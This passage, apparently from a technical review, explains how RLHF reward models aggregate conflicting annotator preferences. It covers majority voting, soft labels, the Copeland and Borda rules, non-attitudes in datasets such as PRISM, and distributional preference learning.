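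In all five countries, people's positions centred near the balanced answers, with many people on each side. The models varied much less. In English, all 21 answered almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

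The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. People chose among answers that the researchers had designed to differ, while the models wrote their own. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Each person's position on the two dimensions was based on only about 14 prompts, so part of the spread among people is due to chance, though chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

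This affects which candidate answers annotators see. When the researchers sampled four answers independently from one model, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. When they instead asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, so the models were able to write such answers but usually didn't by default.

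The researchers also tested whether this limits what a model can learn. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in annotator that always chose answers according to one kind of value, such as traditional values, and trained Llama models on its choices. With independently sampled candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed that value hardly more than before, even when the candidates came from the 21 different models in PRISM. With deliberately varied candidates from a single model, they expressed it more strongly than the original model around 70–90% of the time. The stand-in annotator was the same in every case, so the difference came from the answers it could choose between.

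### Answers without opinions

Annotators have to respond even when they have no view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when survey interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some RLHF data consists of non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine preferences.

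Researchers searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 25 of these, they judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. One participant, for example, rated a chatbot's standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever they noticed first. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

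These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most of PRISM is noise. Some of the inconsistency may also be reasonable, because participants often saw several answers side by side. A greeting that deserved 50 on its own might get 10 next to a much warmer one.

The paper's larger test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. For each person, the researchers measured how much the ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The researchers then simulated panels by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators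 changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% figure may be too high. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% includes both groups of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the label of only about 11% of prompts.

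The measure also has a problem, because two prompts about self-harm can differ a great deal in how dangerous they are. An annotator whose ratings reflect this will seem less consistent than one who gives every such prompt a 90. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore be between discerning annotators and uniformly strict ones. Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words provide better evidence. On these, 16.7% of annotators' pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help tampering with a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. But the dataset had only three pairs of reworded prompts.

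Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that a person who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. They haven't shown that filtering makes a better reward model. But they estimate that checking consistency by showing annotators 5% of items a second time would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers would need to run this check during annotation, because age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

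### Prompts with several acceptable answers

An annotator can have firm views and still accept more than one answer, as the Malaysian participants in the study by Chua and colleagues often did. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, and at least two of the three judges accepted answer A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. If the researchers had kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt, A would have won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14. The training target would then have included C far less often than A, even though most judges accepted C on nearly as many prompts.

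Much of A's lead probably comes from the way ties were settled. Only three people judged each prompt, so two or three answers often had the same number of acceptances, and Chua and colleagues write that the choice between them may be arbitrary. If each judge had accepted every answer with the same 65% probability, and ties had gone to the earlier letter, A would have won about 56 prompts, B about 31 and C about 19, which is close to the actual result. A model trained only on the winners would learn A's popularity as a preference, even though it could be mostly an accident of labelling.

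Prompts with several good answers are also harder for reward models. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three people to estimate, for each of 150 pairs of answers, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. It then compared their average estimates with the predictions of a then-popular open reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for those with several. The human figures were guesses about other people rather than actual votes, but they fit the idea that one annotator's choice is a poor guide to a population's preferences when there is no single right answer.

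### What disagreement means in each role

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have: extending the designers' judgments, providing evidence or exercising authority. In his view, their role determines whether the developer should respond to a disagreement between annotators by finding out who is right, recording the split or letting the majority decide.

When annotators are supposed to choose as the designers would, disagreement among them is mostly error, so it makes sense to reduce their votes to one label.

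Whether a majority vote improves a label depends on what the label is meant to measure. On a factual question, a majority is more reliable than a single annotator if the annotators judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. But if the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, the label should record how opinion is split. If 80% of people find a joke acceptable, the correct estimate is 80%, and a majority vote of five introduces an error by raising it to 94.2%.

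Annotators with authority decide what the system should do, without necessarily claiming to have found a correct answer. Majority rule is the usual way to make such decisions, and many philosophers think it gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. Coyne adds that this reason is stronger when people vote on many issues and have a chance to win some. But in the college chatbot example, low-income students could lose every vote about financial aid. A developer might then give their votes more weight, but Coyne thinks this choice needs a moral argument.

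A single comparison can involve all of these roles. An annotator who prefers one answer about vaccines may be judging whether the dose is right, whether the tone is preachy, and whether a chatbot should give medical advice at all. Coyne recommends asking about such questions separately and handling the disagreement on each in its own way. Developers who ask only which answer is better have to handle disagreement on all three in the same way.

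### How often annotators disagree

Until recently, outsiders could hardly study disagreement in public preference data, because either one person had judged each pair or the publisher had released only a combined label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual judgments behind two datasets, with help from the datasets' creators. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

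One study found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. It counted preferences as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone had called a tie or had only a slight preference. The datasets used different prompts and ways of responding, so the gap doesn't show that one group of annotators was more divided.

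The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to identify the causes, and often found several for one pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators differed over which length they preferred. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, prompts that could be interpreted in more than one way to 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, to 14% and 24%.

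These results are evidence against treating disagreement as random error, but most of the disagreements weren't about moral or political values either. The closest to value conflicts were disputes over safety and refusals. In MultiPref, safety was a factor in 16% of disagreements, and 20% involved a choice between two different ways of refusing. Neither cause appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. A dataset can therefore contain a lot of disagreement but little information about how people's values differ.

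### Combining several votes

A developer with several judgments of the same pair can take a majority vote, average the votes, drop the pair if the votes are too divided, or keep every vote as a separate comparison. This choice matters a lot in the college chatbot example. Suppose the company collects many comparisons between answers with and without the grant information. It draws the users for each comparison at random from a population in which 80% prefer the answer without the grant.

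If one user judges each pair, about 80% of the labels favour that answer. If three users vote, it wins when all three choose it or when exactly two do:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The same calculation for five users gives 0.942. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, give the formula for the gap in reward that best fits a share $p$ of the labels:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

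Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts the share of labels favoring one response over another into a gap in reward scores. A share of 80% gives a gap of 1.39. If each label is instead the majority vote of five users, the share rises to 94.2% and the gap to 2.79, so majority voting roughly doubles the fitted gap even though no user's preference has changed.

| Labelling method | Labels against the grant answer | Fitted reward gap | Pairs dropped |
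|---|---|---|---|
| One user judges each pair | 80% | 1.39 | None |
| Three users, every vote kept or averaged | 80% | 1.39 | None |
| Three users, majority vote | 89.6% | 2.15 | None |
| Five users, majority vote | 94.2% | 2.79 | None |
| Three users, only unanimous pairs kept | 98.5% | 4.16 | 48% |

Majority voting also widens closer splits. If 60% of users prefer one answer, a majority of five people favours it 68% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77.

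In this example, dropping disputed pairs exaggerates the majority most of all, though it may look like a neutral way to clean the data. A group of three is 64 times as likely to agree unanimously on the majority's choice as on the minority's. The company would discard almost half of its pairs, and only 1.5% of the rest would reflect the low-income students' view. Developers do use such filters. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. On topics where almost every pair is disputed, the reward model must then rely on what it has learned from comparisons on other topics.

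Averaging gives a soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes how to do this with MultiPref. An answer gets one vote whether an annotator judges it clearly or slightly better, and a tie gives each answer half a vote. For a single pair, training on the soft label has the same best fit as training on every vote separately. However, if the developer keeps every vote in HelpSteer2, a pair with five annotators counts for more than one with three, while soft labels can give both the same weight.

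Averaging annotators' scores can reverse the result of a majority vote. Suppose three annotators give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while a fourth gives A a 1 and B a 5. Three of the four prefer A, but B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3.25.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that soft labels preserve legitimate disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. It also describes weighted votes, which give more weight to annotators the developer judges more reliable. On questions of taste, though, measuring reliability by agreement with others would give less weight to people in the minority.

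The best argument for majority voting is that it removes random error. Suppose that 30% of the votes about the grant were coin flips. The share against the grant answer would then fall from 80% to 71%, and majority votes among three users would bring it back to 79.6%, almost exactly the true split. If none of the votes were random, the same procedure would overshoot the true 80% and give 89.6%. The company can't tell from one vote per user how many votes were random, so it has a practical reason to repeat some items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

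For datasets with only one vote per pair, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model produce ten artificial votes on each pair. They used these votes to set a margin, which is how far the reward model should score the winning answer above the other. The margin was 1 when the artificial votes were unanimous and 0 when they were evenly split. On prompts with several correct answers, the reward model's correlation with the human estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The improvement was small and depended on the language model's predictions of how people disagree.

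Keeping every vote doesn't guarantee that a reward model will recognise disputed questions. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on majority labels and another on all individual votes, and tested both on pairs from outside the training data. They measured the probability each model gave to the answer it favoured. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels averaged 79% on pairs where no annotator had opposed the majority's choice, and 80% on pairs where preferences diverged. The model trained on every vote averaged 67% and 66%.

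Keeping every vote made the model less confident about all pairs, not just diverging ones. In HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels was 72% confident about diverging pairs and 75% confident about the others, while the model trained on every vote was 68% and 72% confident. The calculation for the chatbot assumed that the reward model can fit each pair exactly. A real reward model has to predict from the text alone how people would split on a pair it has never seen, and these models did that badly. Ali and colleagues have since compared how different ways of handling disagreement affect the trained models' behaviour.

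### How majority labels lead to the Copeland rule

With more than two answers to a prompt, majority labels can also change which one comes first. To see why, suppose that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, Halpern and colleagues show, the scores satisfy an equation for every answer $i$:

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) = \sum_{k \neq i} P(i \succ k)$$

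The left side adds up the reward model's predicted chances that answer $i$ beats each of the others. The right side adds up the shares of labels in which it won. If the left side were smaller, raising the answer's score would improve the fit, and if it were larger, lowering the score would. An answer with a higher score always has a higher total on the left, so the scores rank the answers by their totals on the right. With individual votes, this ranking matches the ranking by Borda score, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred.

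A majority vote replaces every share above one half with 1 and every share below it with 0. The total on the right then counts how many other answers this one beats by a majority. Ranking answers by that number is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland described in 1951. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model fitted to majority labels follows this rule.

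Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers, A, B and C. 51 people rank A first and the other 49 rank it last, while 90 of the 100 prefer B to C. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so it wins two majorities, B wins one and C wins none. A reward model trained on majority labels therefore puts A first. If the developer keeps every vote, A's vote shares against the other two answers add up to 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, while B's add up to 0.49 + 0.90 = 1.39, so B comes first.

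Xiao and colleagues see the Copeland result as an advantage. A is the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, and they consider it a basic requirement that a voting rule rank such an answer first. The rule's drawback is that it ignores the size of a majority. A's two wins, by 2 points each, each count the same as B's win by 80. If 98 people had ranked A first instead of 51, its count would still be two.

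The size of the gaps between fitted scores no longer means much either. If the majority labels put the answers in a consistent order, no finite scores fit them best, because widening the gaps always lowers the loss. The gaps then depend on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for large scores. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each answer has one win and all three get the same reward. Training on those labels therefore doesn't teach a model to favour any of the three, even if each majority was large.

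According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects have reduced their data to majority labels before fitting a reward model. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers can get the same ranking without taking a majority vote. If only one person judges each pair, the share of judges who prefer a given response is already 0 or 1, and the ordinary method ranks responses by counting their wins. They suggest this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical faults.

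But those wins may not reflect what most annotators prefer. Suppose a different annotator, chosen at random, judges each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, while B does so 44% of the time and C 5%. In the remaining 25%, the choices form a cycle in which each answer wins once. If one annotator instead ranks all three answers, as InstructGPT's contractors did, A comes first 51% of the time. The reward model still counts wins correctly for that prompt, but the result depends on who was assigned the task.

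## How the reward model ranks answers when annotators disagree

Counting wins is also a way to run an election, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

In a Borda count, a candidate gets one point each time a voter prefers it to a rival, so asking every voter about every pair of candidates would give the same totals as collecting rankings. An answer's Borda score is the average version of this total, the answer's average chance of being preferred to another answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators' choices conflict, a reward model that can give each answer any score ranks the answers by their Borda scores.

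### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people compare colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

Red gets 2 points from each of two people and 1 point from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 points from its three first places, and green gets 2. Red therefore wins the Borda count, and a reward model fitted to these preferences gives red the highest score.

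Yet three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner and, more strongly, the first choice of a majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find red's victory counterintuitive and think a language model trained on these preferences should answer blue.

Including green changes which color the reward model scores highest, although nobody ranks green first. If people could choose only between red and blue, blue would win by three votes to two, and the reward model would score it about 0.41 above red. With green included, red scores about 0.31 above blue, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Red moves ahead because all five people prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to green.

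The example counts every pair the same number of times, so unequal sampling isn't the cause. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also reports that fitted rewards can contradict the majority's ranking even when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, apart from ties, only such a cycle can prevent a Condorcet winner. A group with a cycle can still have a winner, since a majority may prefer some other answer to each one in the cycle.

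### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda score

Take one prompt with $n$ candidate answers, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. Let $p_{ik}$ be the share of comparisons in which answer $i$ beat answer $k$, so that $p_{ki} = 1 - p_{ik}$, and let $r_i$ be the reward of answer $i$. Apart from a constant factor, the logistic loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i<k} \Big[\, p_{ik} \log \sigma(r_i - r_k) + p_{ki} \log \sigma(r_k - r_i) \,\Big]$$

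Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which starts with the slope of this loss. A change in $r_i$ affects only the pairs that include answer $i$. The slope of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, so the pair $i$ and $k$ contributes

$$-p_{ik}\big(1 - \sigma(r_i - r_k)\big) + (1 - p_{ik})\,\sigma(r_i - r_k) = \sigma(r_i - r_k) - p_{ik}$$

To get the slope for $r_i$, take the predicted chance that $i$ beats each other answer $k$, subtract the observed share of comparisons in which it did, and add up these differences over all $k$.

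At the lowest loss, every slope must be zero. Otherwise, a small change in some reward would improve the fit. For each answer $i$, this gives the equation, already used for majority labels, that matches predicted to observed wins:

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) = \sum_{k \neq i} p_{ik}$$

The model predicts each answer's average success exactly, even though it can be wrong about every pair. The loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so any rewards that satisfy these equations are a best fit.

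It remains to show that a higher total means a higher reward. The totals for two answers are awkward to compare because each leaves out a different term. An imaginary comparison of each answer with itself solves this. The answer wins half of such comparisons, and $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so both sides grow by one half. The left side now runs over all $n$ answers and has the same form for each of them:

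$$f(r_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{k \neq i} p_{ik}, \qquad \text{where } f(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sigma(t - r_k)$$

The logistic function always increases, so $f$ does too. If answer $i$ has more observed wins in total than answer $j$, then $f(r_i) > f(r_j)$, so $r_i > r_j$. The converse holds by the same argument, so the fitted rewards and the Borda scores rank the answers in the same order.

For the colours, if red's reward is set to 0, the equations give blue about −0.31 and green about −1.55.

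| Pair | People who prefer the first colour | Chance predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| Red and green | 100% | 82.4% |
| Blue and green | 60% | 77.6% |

Each prediction is off by nearly 18 percentage points, and the model predicts the wrong majority between red and blue. But the errors cancel out for each colour. Red's predicted chances add up to 140%, as do its observed shares of 40% and 100%.

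No other rewards could fit all three pairs. Red would have to score 0.41 below blue to match the 40% who prefer red to blue, and green would also have to score 0.41 below blue to match the 60% who prefer blue to green. Red and green would then have equal rewards, so the model would predict an even split between them, but everyone prefers red to green.

A cycle is even harder to fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of annotators prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first, as with Ana, Bob and Carla. To match these preferences, the reward model would have to score each answer about 0.69 above the next one around the circle, which is impossible because each answer would then score above itself. The best fit is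 again a three-way tie, which predicts an even split for every pair.

RLHF then uses these rewards to train the policy. Halpern and colleagues point out that, at the exact optimum, training also multiplies an answer's probability by a larger factor the higher the answer is in the Borda order. With a KL coefficient of 1, a model that was equally likely to name each colour before training would afterwards name red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. But a model that strongly favoured blue before training could still mostly name blue afterwards.

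### Where the result comes from

The mathematics is much older than language models. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Zermelo applied it to matches between competitors. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, his method ranks the players by how many matches they won. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) applied the method to votes.

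According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation that matches predicted to observed wins already appears in Zermelo's work and in Bradley and Terry's. Both works assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, meaning that everyone shares one underlying reward and departs from it only by chance. Borda's rule and majority rule can't conflict under that assumption, because the answer with the highest reward beats every other answer more than half the time and also has the highest average win rate. Anderson and colleagues later stated the ranking result in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, where annotators may really want different things.

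The rule is Borda's and could not be a count of first choices, because the reward model receives only the share of votes for each pair. Suppose two annotators rank three answers B, A, C and C, A, B, so that neither puts A first. If they had instead ranked them A, B, C and C, B, A, one of them would have put A first, but the vote shares would be the same, since every pair splits evenly in both cases.

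Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, Borda's is essentially the only one that works without this information. Other kinds of rule can also work from the shares. For example, the Copeland rule counts majority wins, and it puts blue first in the colour example.

### The conditions of the theorem

The proof needs several conditions:

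- Annotators compare every pair of candidate answers to the prompt equally often.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, whatever it gives the others.
- Training finds the rewards with the lowest loss, and these rewards are finite.
- If the ranking is to reflect a whole population, there must be enough comparisons for the recorded shares to match the population's.

The result doesn't require the last condition. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves it for any finite set of votes with the same number on each pair. The fit then follows the Borda count of those votes, which may differ by chance from the population's if there are few votes.

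The same paper warns that the result may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others. In the colour example, if a developer collects twice as many comparisons of red with blue as of either colour with green, the fitted rewards of red and blue are equal. With three times as many, blue comes first, even though red still has the higher average chance of winning against the other two colours. The extra comparisons increase the model's penalty for contradicting the majority between red and blue.

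Halpern and colleagues allow for a more realistic kind of unevenness, in which both answers in each pair come independently from the same source, such as a language model that writes some answers more often than others. The theorem still holds, but the Borda score becomes a weighted average in which common opponents count more. If the model names red and blue twice as often as green, red and blue tie. The ranking therefore depends on what the model tends to write as well as on what people want.

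The best-fitting rewards aren't finite if, for example, one answer wins every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared rewards to keep them finite. The equation for each answer then gains a term that rises with that answer's reward, so the answers stay in the same order.

The second condition is the least realistic. A neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one answer's reward also changes others, and the result may not hold.

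Real datasets also differ from the setting of the proof. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked all the answers to a prompt, every pair received one comparison, as the theorem requires, but all the judgments usually came from the same person. Other datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so an answer's Borda score is just its share of the votes against the other answer. Any broader ranking comes from what the model has learned from other prompts. The theorem describes exactly how an idealised fit behaves, and it is reasonable to expect trained reward models to show a similar tendency, but not to produce exactly the same order.

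### Compromise or blandness

Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. An answer can rank highly because many people prefer it to most alternatives, even if a majority would prefer one particular alternative to it. Polarising answers do worse because the people who dislike them rank them below nearly everything else.

In the colour example, this is an argument for red. Two people rank it first and the other three rank it second. Three people rank blue first, but the other two rank it last. A group choosing a colour for a shared room might well settle on red.

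The classic objection is that the same tendency rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) raise a similar worry about language models, arguing that Borda's rule ranks broad second choices above the favourites of an intense majority, which may produce models whose answers feel like a safe average.

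Both descriptions can overstate how often the middle option wins. Suppose the college chatbot has a third candidate answer that mentions the Pell Grant in one sentence. The 80 high-income users prefer the answer without the grant, then the short mention, then the full explanation. The 20 low-income users rank them in the opposite order. The short mention is everyone's second choice, and many people would consider it the obvious compromise. But it gets only 100 points, while the answer without the grant gets 160.

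If the users split 60 to 40, the short mention would also lose, by 100 points to 120. If the candidates also included a vaguer mention that everyone ranked third out of four, the short mention would win, with 200 points to 180 for the answer without the grant. So whether the rule produces a compromise depends on which other answers are available.

With $n$ candidate answers, an answer that more than $(n-1)/n$ of annotators rank first always has the highest Borda score. This threshold is two-thirds for three answers and three-quarters for four. Blue's 60% in the colour example is below both thresholds, while the 80% of users who prefer to leave out the grant is above both. Borda's rule can protect a minority from a narrow majority, but it does little for the low-income students.

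The disagreement about red and blue is partly about whether green is irrelevant. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model's choice between two answers should depend, wherever possible, only on how people compare those two. A defender of Borda could reply that green carries information, because the two people who prefer red to blue put green between them, while the three who prefer blue put red immediately after it. This might mean the two care more about the choice, but it might equally be an accident of which colours were on offer, and pooled comparisons don't record how much anyone cares.

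### When one annotator judges each pair

Xiao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about majorities. They prove that standard RLHF satisfies two majority principles if exactly one annotator judges each pair of answers. The first is that the rewards must follow the majority's ranking if the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent one. The second is that any Condorcet winner must get the highest reward. The colour example violates both, since the majority's ranking is blue, red, green.

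The results are compatible because both follow from the equation that matches predicted to observed wins, but the shares in that equation represent different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of the whole population that prefers one answer to another, such as 60% for blue over red. Xiao and colleagues use the share of the recorded votes, which is 0 or 1 when a pair of answers gets only one vote. In that case, an answer that wins all its recorded comparisons has more wins than any other answer, so it ranks first, but the majority that the theorem respects for each pair is a single annotator's vote.

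This guarantees nothing about the majority of the population, because the result depends on who judged each pair. In a population split the same way as the five, randomly drawn judges would choose blue in both of its comparisons only 36% of the time.

The assumption also holds less well once a reward model learns from many prompts. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 differently worded requests to name a nice colour, with one randomly chosen judge for each pair of colours on each request. If the model could fit every request separately, it would follow the individual judges, as Xiao and colleagues assume. But if it treats the requests as alike, it fits the average of all the judgments. The shares return to about 40%, 60% and 100%, and red comes first again. Developers want reward models to generalise across similar requests in this way, so a single vote per pair doesn't remove the influence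 of the Borda rule.

Some majority principles fail under the one-annotator assumption. Xiao and colleagues show that the fitted reward model can fail to rank an answer first even when more than half of the annotators do, though this principle is hard to apply when nobody has given a full ranking. The reward model can also violate unanimity. If the single annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, every recorded vote between A and B favours A, but the model gives them equal rewards.

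Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", because it results from developers collecting only one judgment of each pair of answers to save money. If developers collected several judgments of each pair and kept them as separate comparisons, RLHF would no longer be guaranteed to agree with the majority.

### Estimating a spread of scores

The Borda theorem doesn't depend on why annotators' choices conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues write $z$ for a comparison's hidden context, the influences on it that the reward model doesn't receive. If $u(a,z)$ is the utility of answer $a$ in context $z$, the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$ is

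$$P(a \succ b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

In the colour example, $z$ is which of the five people is choosing. It could also be a fact that only the annotator knew, or a random error of judgment. A developer should respond differently to each of these, but each affects the reward model only through the share of votes.

To detect such effects, the same researchers propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each answer a bell curve with its own average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and sets the chance that $a$ beats $b$ at

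$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function similar to the logistic one. If $a$'s average is 1 point higher, $a$ wins about 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5 and about 64% of the time when both are 2. The categorical version instead divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

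The reward model can estimate the spread because divisive and mediocre answers win and lose in different patterns. A mediocre answer usually loses to good answers and beats bad ones. An answer that half of the annotators love and half hate wins about half of its comparisons against both, which a wide distribution of scores can reproduce but a single score can't.

The first test used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's benefit equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden variable with two equally likely values. Every option's average benefit therefore equalled its number, but its Borda score could differ. Option 0.7 had a Borda score of 0.8, while option 0.9 scored only 0.5, the same as option 0.4.

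An ordinary reward model learned scores that closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the average benefits. This directly supports the theorem, though in a far simpler setting than language. The DPL models gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, where the hidden variable mattered.

For a test on language, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, on Anthropic's public comparisons. Annotators had judged some of the pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the reward model doesn't receive the criterion. The researchers measured hidden context with a statistic called explained variance:

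$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the answers' average scores}}{\text{variance of the averages} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

A value of 1 means the answers account for all the variation in scores. Lower values mean more of the variation comes from hidden context.

| Training data | Mean-and-variance version | Categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
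| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In the mean-and-variance version, the variance within a typical answer was about an eighth of the variance between answers when the data covered helpfulness alone. For the combined data, it was nearly nine-tenths. The conflict between the two criteria showed up in both versions, even though no label identified it. But the two versions' values differ so much that a single value means little on its own. For example, the categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same value that the mean-and-variance version gave for the combined data.

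The researchers had to strengthen the conflict to get this result. In Anthropic's original data, most of the helpfulness prompts were innocent requests, and most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad answers. A reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt, so the context wasn't really hidden. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the dataset using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment shows that DPL can detect two deliberately mixed criteria, but it didn't test whether DPL can detect groups of annotators with different values.

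Carelessness, an ambiguous instruction and a moral disagreement can all produce a wide distribution, and the method doesn't identify which of them did or which annotators were on which side. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest distributions before releasing a model.

They also tried using the spread to choose between answers. They collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of the pairs. For a prompt that asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the mean-and-variance version gave the harmful response a higher average score, probably because that response did what the user asked, but also a wider distribution.

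The researchers then scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the average. This more cautious scoring reduced the share of pairs in which the categorical version preferred the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The mean-and-variance version preferred the harmful response in 20.3% of pairs, down from 30.5%, and its accuracy fell by two percentage points.

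Cautious scoring makes sense when annotators disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. On questions of taste or politics, it would lower the score of any answer that divides people, so a dull answer could outrank one with a higher average score. A developer who uses cautious scoring has still chosen how to settle disagreements.

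## Why pooled comparisons hide how much people care

Every win adds the same amount to an answer's Borda score, whether the annotator slightly preferred the answer or badly needed it. The score therefore doesn't measure preference intensity, which is how much difference an answer makes to a person. The college chatbot example shows how much this can matter.

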